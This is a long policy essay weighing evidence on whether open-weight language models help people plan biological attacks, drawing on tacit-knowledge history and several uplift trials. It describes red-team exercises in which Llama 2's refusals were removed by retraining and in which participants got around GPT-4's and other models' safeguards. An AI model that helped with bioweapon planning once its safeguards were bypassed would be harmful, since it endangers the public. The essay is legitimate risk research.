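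Defenders of open models can reply that a restriction has to meet the same standard. The calculation above assumes that the delay prevents all of the harm. If nine out of ten attackers would use another model instead, the delay prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the chance of danger has to exceed 10% before delay is worthwhile. The share of harm prevented therefore needs evidence too. Otherwise a critic who imagines a large enough disaster could justify restricting anything, including search engines and university chemistry courses. Kapoor and colleagues ask policymakers for "sufficient justification" before they impose heavy compliance costs on open developers. They also point out that open developers can hardly comply with a rule that holds them responsible for what strangers do with a model.

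The reply is fair, but it also applies to the benefits of openness. Kapoor and colleagues describe many of these as theoretical and say that the size of the economic ones is "largely undocumented". If analysts counted only demonstrated effects, they would have little to weigh on either side, and the default would be whatever the law already allows, which in the United States is release. NTIA said its approach followed a long-standing policy of supporting wide access to digital technology. That is a reasonable default, but it is a choice about how to act under uncertainty and does not follow from the evidence on marginal risk.

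The demand for evidence is therefore more convincing as a standard for research than as a rule for decisions. Asking developers to test for added risk before release is one way to keep the standard without leaving every decision to the default, since they have the model first and the test is still useful then. A duty to run a test and publish the result is much lighter than a duty to prove a model safe. Meta could easily afford a controlled trial with novices, though a university group releasing a small model might not.

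## The case that printed knowledge is not usable skill

People who say "I could find this in a textbook" are usually right about themselves and others with a similar education, who know which textbook to open, can follow what it says, and notice when a passage makes no sense. Critics of the textbook claim argue that many people cannot do these things, and that a language model can do some of them for its user. They accept that the facts are public but dispute the claim about how much effort it takes to use them.

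Several of the best-known critics work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist there and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the student experiment and the Llama 2 exercise with colleagues in 2023. In *Public Weights?*, his SecureBio colleague Jeff Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2023) compared an unrestricted model to an experienced virologist who is always on call. He wrote that the information needed to make one dangerous virus is scattered across the internet and hard for most people to assemble, but that such a virologist could guide them through it. Another supporter, in a forum discussion, thought that people who find scientific papers easy to use underestimate how much abilities vary, including among people who want to do harm.

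Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models could give more people access to existing capabilities, even if they don't enable the most skilled people to do anything new.

### What a tutor adds to a text

Suppose someone who has never gardened has a potted lemon tree whose leaves are turning yellow. Everything they need to know is in print, but they still have a lot to do before they can use it.

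| Task | With books and web pages | With a good tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Find the scattered pieces | Watering, soil and pests are in different places, and the owner has to guess which matter | The owner describes the tree and gets the relevant pieces together |
| Choose between conflicting sources | One guide recommends watering every week, another only when the soil is dry | The tutor asks where the tree stands and explains which advice fits |
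| Put the steps in order | Each guide covers its own step | The tutor suggests checking the roots before adding fertiliser |
| Understand the explanation | The guide mentions "interveinal chlorosis" | The tutor explains that the leaf turns yellow while its veins stay green |
| Ask a follow-up question | The owner has to start another search | The owner asks whether hard tap water could be the cause |
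| Work out what went wrong | The guide lists a dozen reasons why leaves fall | The tutor asks what changed last week and narrows the list |

A search engine helps more with finding information than with working out what went wrong, because a beginner often cannot describe the problem in words that lead to the right page. A tutor hears about the learner's actual mistake, which the writer of a book has to guess in advance.

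Comparing a model to a tutor assumes that the tutor is good. A tutor who confidently gives wrong answers can leave a beginner worse off than a book would, because beginners are the least able to notice the errors. The argument therefore depends on how reliable the model is, and later versions of a model that was useless to novices in 2023 may be useful to them.

One reader of *Propaganda or Science*, who has a degree in molecular biology, doubted that many people both need a tutor and are able to use one. The reader argued that following complicated instructions is hard, and that anyone who can do it could probably have found the information elsewhere. That is probably true of some people, but following instructions is a different skill from compiling them, and many people can assemble a wardrobe from a leaflet they could not have written.

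### Two experiments from 2023

The first experiment, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), took place in a class at MIT. Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and use several other chatbots, including some open models. They could also use search engines on their own devices.

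The chatbots named four viruses that specialists already considered possible pandemic threats, outlined how scientists obtain them, and pointed the groups to published laboratory methods. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have picked the same methods. The chatbots also left out at least one important detail, and this made one virus seem easier to obtain than it is. Some chatbots refused occasional requests, but one group met no refusals.

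These results suggest that chatbots could help non-scientists find scattered information and choose among sources. The evidence is weak, as Soice and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section by calling the work "a qualitative classroom exercise". The researchers kept no detailed records and based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, so they knew more than an ordinary beginner about what to ask. Nobody tried to carry out a laboratory procedure, or even had time to ask a chatbot to explain one step by step. The paper drew a much stronger conclusion than this evidence supports, stating that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

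The second experiment concerned open weights directly. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, ranging from complete non-experts to biology graduate students who did not specialise in viruses. They pretended to be terrorists seeking a historical influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably fail to spread.

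Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2 side by side: Meta's version with its safeguards, and a "Spicy" version that outside developers had retrained to stop refusing. Participants could also search the web for papers the models mentioned. They had instructions to make their bad intentions obvious, which 11 of the 17 followed closely.

The design makes more sense as a simulation of a future model than as a test of Llama 2. Gopal and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a developer built a model with nearly perfect safeguards and then released its weights. Llama 2's safeguards were far from perfect, so the researchers used blatant requests, which the model almost always refused. The Spicy version nearly always tried to answer the same requests. Safeguards that a user can remove cheaply therefore offer no protection once the weights are public, however well they worked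 before.

To judge how far the participants got, the researchers privately listed the key information needed for several possible routes and compared the list with the chat logs. Nobody obtained enough information to complete any route in the one to three hours available. In the paper, several participants made "impressive progress" and only one came very close, whereas The Decoder's *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds* reported that several had come very close.

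When participants missed something on the list, the researchers asked the Spicy model for it themselves and found that it could answer if asked the right question. They also found that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". Participants often could not do this, and they wasted considerable time on false statements and invented references. One described the models mainly as a good starting point for searching online.

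Llama 2 was thus poor at tutoring, and Gopal and colleagues wrote that the AI models of the time had arguably not reached the point at which open release does more harm than good, though they expected future models to reach it. Two years later, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, as quoted in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025).

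Gopal and colleagues argued that a model can act as a tutor. They also wrote that it lets people quickly judge whether an idea is feasible, and that this affects what they do. If so, a model could raise both the number of people who try and the share who succeed. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because the participants were only pretending.

### The missing comparison group

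The second experiment had no group that used only the internet, so it could show what removing the refusals does, but not what either model adds to a search engine. In a forum discussion, one critic argued that the 30-minute result depends on the user recognising wrong answers about virology, and that anyone who can do so is already expert enough to need little help. The follow-up questions have a similar weakness, because the researchers who asked them knew what was missing and how to ask for it.

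The researchers had given the Spicy model extra training on published virology articles, and critics of the paper's first version also complained that the dangerous information might have come from those articles and not from Llama 2. In the second version, the researchers state that this training made no appreciable difference. *Propaganda or Science* objects that the paper describes no experiment to support this.

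One of the paper's authors replied to the essay and conceded the main point. The author wrote that a group with only a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author agreed that the study did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the prediction about future ones. In a separate discussion, an author said they were quite uncertain whether Llama 2's help with planning outweighed its errors when compared with Google.

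Critics asked why the team had run a small experiment on a current model if its argument was about future ones. The author who had answered the essay agreed that this was a reasonable criticism. The team might have made the same case without the experiment, but thought policymakers would find it clearer if they could see non-experts using a model.

Kaufman thought the paper had mixed up two claims. In his view, it showed convincingly that people can easily remove the safeguards of a model with public weights, but not that a model without safeguards already helps people obtain a pandemic virus. He wanted a follow-up that included a group with no model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%. Even this comparison would be imperfect, he added, because outside an experiment people can take a biology class or pay an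 expert to answer their questions.

The most useful part of the exchange concerned the value of tutoring in a laboratory. The author who had conceded the main point asked people confident that models would not help with weapons whether they would also bet on models having almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. A reader wanted evidence that attackers are held back by a lack of tutoring rather than by the difficulty of manufacturing. The author replied that, as a newcomer to a synthetic biology lab, most of their questions had been about how to check whether a step had worked, not how to hold the equipment. A senior student used to answer such questions, which a model could probably answer now.

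*Propaganda or Science* replies that a closed model already answers ordinary laboratory questions, most of which people can ask without revealing any bad intention. If the danger lies in good teaching about innocent topics, restricting open weights removes little of it. This is a strong reply because the paper accepts that models make good tutors and still denies that open ones add much risk. Critics must either show that an attacker would need help with matters that a closed model refuses to discuss, or argue that the developer of a closed model can notice a worrying pattern across many innocent questions.

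Kaufman also commented that researchers in this field often hold back their most convincing examples because publishing them could help an attacker. He acknowledged that researchers can misread these examples, and that secrecy makes such errors hard to correct. The essay's author replied that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding.

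Funding was contentious because the essay had suggested that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of this research, was getting the conclusions it wanted. One commenter pointed out that the foundation had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote the essay's main source for the opposite view, so its funding is weak evidence against either side.

### Why small gains among many people can matter

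The claim that textbooks already teach what models do can be true for everyone who makes it and still mislead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause mass harm, and 10 of them have scientific training. With books alone, 50% of the trained people and 0.1% of the untrained can assemble the knowledge they need. That is 5 trained people and about 1 untrained person.

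Now suppose a model makes no difference to the trained people but raises the untrained people's success rate to 1%. About 10 of them now succeed, which raises the total to 15, two and a half times what it was. Yet all 10 trained people could truthfully report that the model had told them nothing new. And 99% of the untrained people would still fail, so someone who watched a few of them struggle would probably conclude that the model was useless.

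A model can increase the number of people who have the knowledge to make a weapon without increasing the number who can make one. Suppose half of the trained people who have the knowledge can also do the practical work, and none of the untrained people can. Then an average of 2.5 people can complete an attack with either books or the model, because the nine extra people who get the knowledge from the model cannot do the practical work.

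If one in 20 of the untrained people with a plan can do the practical work, the average rises from about 2.5 to 3.0, or 17%. For the average to double, about 32% of them would have to be able to do it, not far below the 50% for trained people. So a large gain in knowledge among novices adds little danger unless they can also do much of the practical work. These calculations assume that the model gives no help with the practical work itself, and later laboratory trials set out to test this assumption.

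Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, studied the same question with a general model of a chain of steps, in which more capable people have a better chance at each step. They found that a highly capable person or group would be the most likely source of an attack, even though less capable people are far more numerous. But when fewer steps are needed, less capable people can quickly become the more likely source.

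The chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose 10 trained people each have a 90% chance at every step, and 990 untrained people each have a 50% chance. With ten steps, about 3.5 trained people and 1 untrained person finish. With five steps, about 6 trained people and 31 untrained people do. A model that can take over several steps for its user is therefore much more worrying than one that makes a single step easier.

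### Novices or people with some training

Some people who take the risk seriously think this focus on novices is mistaken. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, wrote that the field is "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes their warning that threats from states and organised groups get much less attention as a result.

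People with some training can often make better use of a tutor. An experienced gardener who has never kept a lemon tree needs only one or two answers, can usually recognise a bad answer, and knows how to act on a good one. Similarly, a scientist from a neighbouring field may be missing only a few pieces of knowledge. The people behind well-known attacks also tended to have scientific training, which suggests that this group deserves attention.

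The invented example supports the objection. A model that raised the ten trained people's success rate from 50% to 80% would add 3 people with the necessary knowledge, while the model that made the 990 novices ten times as likely to succeed added 9. But half of the trained people can do the practical work, so those 3 add 1.5 people who can complete an attack. If one in 20 of the novices can do that work, the 9 add fewer than 0.5. Helping the trained people would then be more dangerous, even though their success rate rose by a much smaller factor.

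The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average mass shooter in the United States has no particular expertise. In a forum debate, one participant supposed that one person in a million would want to kill millions. The United States would then have about 300 such people, but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. The other side answered that timing matters more, because a model good enough to guide a complete beginner will already have been helping people with partial training for some time. Waiting for novices to succeed in trials would therefore give a very late warning.

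Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to put realistic numbers on the risk of attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. He chose them partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has the most room to change what they can do. He imagined a future AI system that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning. The table shows his estimates of the share of people who could make a virus in a laboratory.

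| Group | Number of people | Able to do it now | Able to do it with the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| People with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

Righetti also assumed that PhDs are the most likely to try, and that AI would double the share of people in the other two groups who try. Multiplying his figures together, and ignoring the chance that someone stops the attacker, gives PhDs about half of the successful attempts without AI. With AI, people with bachelor's degrees, who are neither specialists nor complete beginners, account for about 70%, the others for about 20%, and PhDs for only 10%.

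Righetti estimated that such an AI system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a small group from 0.15% to about 1%. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave a similar but lower median estimate, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's estimate is extremely uncertain, with a range of 0.15% to 13% around the 1% figure. The scenario also assumes a ten-point gain among people with bachelor's degrees, and a trial that recruits only complete beginners cannot show whether that is realistic.

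## What written instructions leave out

Sociologists and historians of science have found that published instructions are often incomplete even for experts, though both sides of the debate mostly assume that the necessary knowledge is in print. A model that learned from published instructions may have the same gaps, which would support the defenders. But if it can help a user fill them, it offers something that a textbook does not.

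### Copying a laser from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a harmless example, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Physicists elsewhere wanted one. It was fairly small and cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

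Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a working laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Many still failed at first and had to visit or call again. One group outside the seven built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

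Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove its authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other gaps arose because the builders did not know which details mattered. In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave the example of a physicist working from the circuit diagram, who would naturally put one heavy component on the bench. The wire from there to the laser would be too long for the laser to work. A physicist who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold the component close to the laser.

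Builders could also mistake an unimportant detail for an essential one. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of a part and gave the impression that the part needed very precise machining. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not make the part. Two others built working lasers, one by filing the part roughly to shape and the other by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

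Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. A language model is in a similar position, since it may have read every published detail but has never built anything. Still, two failures are not much evidence, and a model can draw on far more reading than these go-betweens could.

Collins acknowledges other limits to the study. He could not rule out that someone might succeed from publications alone. He had also picked a field that suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and few scientists had learned the relevant skills during their training. By the time he wrote, a much more detailed article had appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that wanted to follow it first telephoned the authors, and changed the material of one part as a result. Better writing could therefore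 close some of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. The findings probably apply less to techniques that are decades old and have manuals and university courses.

### Judgement in nuclear weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if the existing designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". Textbooks would still explain the physics, but a new generation would have to recreate much of the designers' skill.

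Part of their evidence comes from interviews with designers at the two main US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, the designers said that even their best computer programs did not remove the need for judgement. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic".

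The other part is historical. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, allowed for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because engineering problems that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard. The Soviet Union then obtained a detailed description of an American bomb from a spy, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original project.

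These delays overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the material. MacKenzie reports further evidence against a strong version of the argument. Livermore's first tests failed even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but the staff had deliberately chosen a new approach instead of copying. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, and most of those countries had little personal contact with an earlier team. The designers also had a motive to stress their own judgement, since some were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time. In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

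Dennis's more modest conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* fits this record better. A lack of tacit knowledge, Dennis writes, probably won't stop a secret weapons programme, but it will make the programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. A government can continue through several years of failure, but a few individuals may run out of money or attract attention. A lack of tacit knowledge could therefore stop a small group even if it would only delay a state.

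### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Officials wanted to know how hard this would be for the next country that tried, which they called the "Nth country". Robert Selden joined the following year, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

The participants could consult open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid secret information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of work.

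The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the experiment, reports that the laboratory considered it a success. Dobson recalled that a senior weapons designer told him the device, if built, would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The drawings were apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to use.

But the only test was hypothetical, and the participants never tried to obtain the material, make the parts or assemble anything. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog, points out that they did not "build" a bomb in any sense of the word. The experiment's report assumed that the imaginary country had a weapons factory and an industry to supply it, with several hundred employees.

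Defenders of open models can cite the experiment with some confidence. In the 1960s, three people produced a credible design using library sources, without a search engine or a language model. If public information was already enough for that, something else must explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons.

A critic can point out that the experiment's three physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and that the laboratory was strict about whom it hired. James Frank, who edited the experiment's report, suggested when asked that not just any three physicists could have done it. The three also had salaries, powerful computers and about three years. A model that could replace even part of their training would provide considerable uplift to someone without it.

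The experiment is good evidence for the content claim, and it supports the harm claim for nuclear weapons as long as the material remains out of reach. It provides little evidence about the effort claim, because no less qualified group attempted the same task. It also does not contradict Collins, who used a much harder test of success. The laboratories he studied had to make a laser fire, while the Livermore physicists had to convince experts that a drawing would work. The British group whose exact copy of a laser failed might well have passed the Livermore test.

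### Chemistry and biology at Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to make chemical and biological weapons. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill, but its biological attacks failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) used insiders' accounts to examine why. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the group a key data point because there are few cases to learn from.

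Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the research, said when the first edition came out that a chemist with appropriate training can "follow the recipe", but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's leading biologist had specialised in viruses and had little of that feel. Other microbes contaminated the cultures. One member fell into a vat of what was meant to be a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning.

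Skill was only one of several differences between the two efforts. The cult could buy what it needed for chemistry on the open market, and it never found an effective way to spread its biological agents. Senior members also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, and the cult interrupted the work several times because it feared the police. One group's history cannot show how much each of these affected the outcome.

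Still, the case suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier in chemistry than in biology, at least for people with the right training. Such people may not need a model either, so the chemical attacks, though alarming, support the textbook claim. The cult's virologist was only partly trained, and a good tutor might help people like him most. A tutor could have explained some of the failures but could not have stopped the cult's leaders from being dishonest about them.

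### Why state biological programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes and found similar problems in these much larger organisations. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that analysts had borrowed their thinking from nuclear weapons, where access to materials and technology matters most. Biological equipment has many peaceful uses and is easy to buy, so they wrongly concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make.

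Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which scientists at a Russian institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. The factory received extensive instructions and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Even then they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions. It took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original.

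In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to where the missing knowledge was held. Some belonged to individuals, who might not know that one of their habits was essential. Some was spread across a team, so that no member knew all of it, and it tended to be lost when the team split up. Some depended on how an organisation arranged its work and whether people could learn from each other. Secret programmes are bad at supporting such learning because they organise themselves to avoid detection.

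The Soviet case is strong evidence that full documentation is not enough, because the people who failed were professionals with government backing. It is weaker evidence about small groups. The factory had to produce a weapon reliably and in quantity, which takes more stages, staff and coordination than making a small amount in a laboratory. A small group would have fewer of these organisational problems, but also far fewer people to solve them.

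### Which missing knowledge a model could supply

*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The difference between "has not been" and "cannot be" matters greatly for a language model. Researchers have proposed several classifications of tacit knowledge, and the following one separates what a model might supply from what it could not.

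| Missing knowledge | Example | What a model that communicates in text could add |
|---|---|---|
| Could be written down, but usually is not | How close a component must be to the laser | A good deal, if someone has mentioned it somewhere or the model can work it out |
| Passed on in conversation | An experienced builder asks what happened and suspects the wire | Some, if the user can describe the problem and the model's advice is right |
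| Learned only with the hands | Riding a bicycle | Advice on how to practise, but not the skill itself |
| Shared among members of a team | A routine that no one person fully knows | Very little |

Models have an obvious advantage with the details in the first row, which papers leave out. Practitioners mention some of them in theses, manuals and online discussions, and a model can bring these together. It may also deduce missing details. An electronics expert who had never seen a TEA laser could probably have guessed what was wrong after hearing about the long wire.

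Better equipment also reduces the amount of knowledge that people can gain only through hands-on practice. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine and train people to use it. Revill and Jefferson similarly argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. These changes happen with or without language models, so they raise the existing risk as well as changing what a model can add.

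Conversation is the hardest row to judge. Personal contact matters even among experts. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a Russian measurement that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, by Collins and Evans, goes further and describes tacit knowledge as something people gain only through social interaction. A model can hold a conversation, but it cannot walk round the laboratory and notice a mistake that the user has not thought to mention. Many current models accept photographs, but these help only if they show the mistake.

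Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the more basic objection that even perfect instructions are only explicit knowledge and don't give anyone the skill to carry them out or adapt them to local conditions.

Beginners' trouble in spotting wrong advice matters most when mistakes take a long time to show. Suppose a laser does not fire, there are ten equally likely causes, and the builder can test one a week. Without help, the builder finds the fault in 5.5 weeks on average. If a model names the right cause half the time and the builder always tests its suggestion first, the average falls to 3.5 weeks. The builder doesn't have to judge the advice, because the test shows whether it was right. But this works only if each test gives a clear result and the builder performs it properly. When a result takes months to appear, or a failure could have several causes at once, bad advice wastes much more time and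 a beginner may never discover that it was bad.

### Is the barrier overstated?

In October 2026 a group of scientists at SecureBio, with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argued that people rely too much on tacit knowledge for reassurance. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, complain that the term covers everything from handling small volumes of liquid to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They rank these skills by how long a novice needs to acquire them:

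- Basic manual techniques take days with supervision, or weeks without it.
- Running a whole procedure in order, and recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing new kinds of failure takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including school pupils, enter an international competition in engineering biological systems each year. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

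The ranking improves on treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. Its lower levels also fit the history, since Collins's physicists and the Soviet factory staff already had basic skills and failed at adapting a process or finding out what was wrong with it. Their failures are therefore weak evidence of how long a beginner needs to learn routine laboratory work.

The figures for students are less persuasive because nearly all of those students learned in laboratories with teachers. The figures show that many people can acquire the skills, but not that many could do so alone and in secret. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentoring, which reading cannot replace. SecureBio itself estimates that basic techniques take weeks instead of days to learn without a supervisor, which is hardly prohibitive. The essay's amateur scientists, some of them teenagers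 working at home, are better evidence on this point, although they could ask for help openly and faced no serious consequences if they failed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that laboratory work is only an early stage in the biorisk chain, and that each later stage can ruin the work done before it. This is convincing for weapons like those in the Soviet arsenal. SecureBio's argument concerns a simpler route, and the disagreement is largely about whether such a route exists and how few skills it needs. The essay asserts that it does exist, but outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of the secrecy Kaufman described.

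If SecureBio is right about basic skills, a reliable model would probably shorten the weeks of unsupervised practice by explaining common mistakes. It might also provide some of the expert judgement that novices would otherwise need years to develop, but this is much less certain. In a 2025 laboratory trial, models often gave novices wrong advice, so Rodriguez, Mak and Admans concluded in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

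## Studies of planning on paper: models against the internet

Researchers can test much of the effort claim without laboratory work. They give one group a language model and the internet, give a similar group the internet alone, and ask both to answer technical questions or plan an imaginary attack. If LeCun was right that "you can get it from Google", the two groups should do about equally well. The 2024 trials seemed to support him, but most later ones do not.

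### The trials behind "no significant uplift"

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the RAND exercise that LeCun cited. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, described a trial of GPT-4. In July, Meta published a trial of its own open-weight models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

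| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three, with some research experience | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Pairs with no formal training, and pairs with some |
| Comparison | Internet alone, or internet plus one of two unnamed models | Internet alone, or internet plus GPT-4 | Internet alone, or internet plus Llama 3 with search tools and a library of papers |
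| Task | Plan a biological attack | Research five separate stages of creating a biological threat | Plan a biological or chemical attack |
| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours | Six hours |
| Scoring | Eight experts, on a 9-point scale | Experts who did not know which group had written an answer, on 10-point scales | Experts scored four stages of each plan |
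| Result | Plans 0.22 points worse with a model (p = 0.64) | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant | No significant difference |

The p-value of 0.64 means that if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. With only 12 teams, though, the estimate is rough. The scores that Mouton and colleagues published for each team imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better.

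Even an effect at the top of that interval would not have produced a good plan. Teams averaged 3.5 points without a model and 3.3 with one, and a plan needed 7 to count as satisfactory. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of summer 2023 could not lead a team to a sound plan, but weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams whose members lacked a background in biology. Two of these also had little experience with language models, and they scored 2.1 and 1.3. The third was very skilled with models and scored 5.2, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging from its chat records, this team seems to have owed the biological part of its plan to careful reading of academic papers and not to its model. As an anecdote, this strongly supports defenders of open models, but the comparison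 is not quite fair, since only four experts scored the plan and they skipped the discussion stage that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

One of the ordinary teams said its model "just saves time" and seemed to contain nothing beyond the published literature. This supports the content claim and counts slightly against the effort claim.

In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 took as long over each task as people without it, usually 20 to 30 minutes, and rated the tasks as equally difficult. The company also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were easier to find online than it had expected. This was the best evidence of the period that a model saved little effort for people who already knew some biology.

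The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 comparisons should produce about one false alarm even if the model has no effect. OpenAI made many comparisons, so it used a much stricter threshold, which none of its results met. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected mainly to the stricter threshold.

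The correction is standard practice, and dropping it after seeing the data would invite the complaint that the study overstated the effect. But while the correction reduces false alarms, it also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI itself wrote that in tests of dangerous capabilities, missing a risk could be much more harmful than raising a false alarm. The result suggests a possible small gain that the trial was too small to confirm.

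### Refusals and small samples

One of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams that had it went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its claims. The study therefore tested models with their refusals in place. People who download open weights can remove the refusals, so the result is weaker evidence about open models than about closed ones.

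In OpenAI's trial, the biologists used a special research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the biologists'. The biologists gained more than three times as many points of accuracy as the students. This may be because they asked better questions or because their model answered them, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations. No students used the research version, although critics of open release most fear people with little training using a model that does not refuse.

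Meta's trial is the most relevant, because it tested open-weight models with people who had no formal training and included chemical attacks. It is also the hardest to assess, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives neither the number of teams nor their scores. The paper says that a preliminary study confirmed the sample was large enough, but readers cannot calculate how large an effect the trial might have missed. Its account of the trial also does not mention removing the models' refusals. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of adding to chemical or biological attacks.

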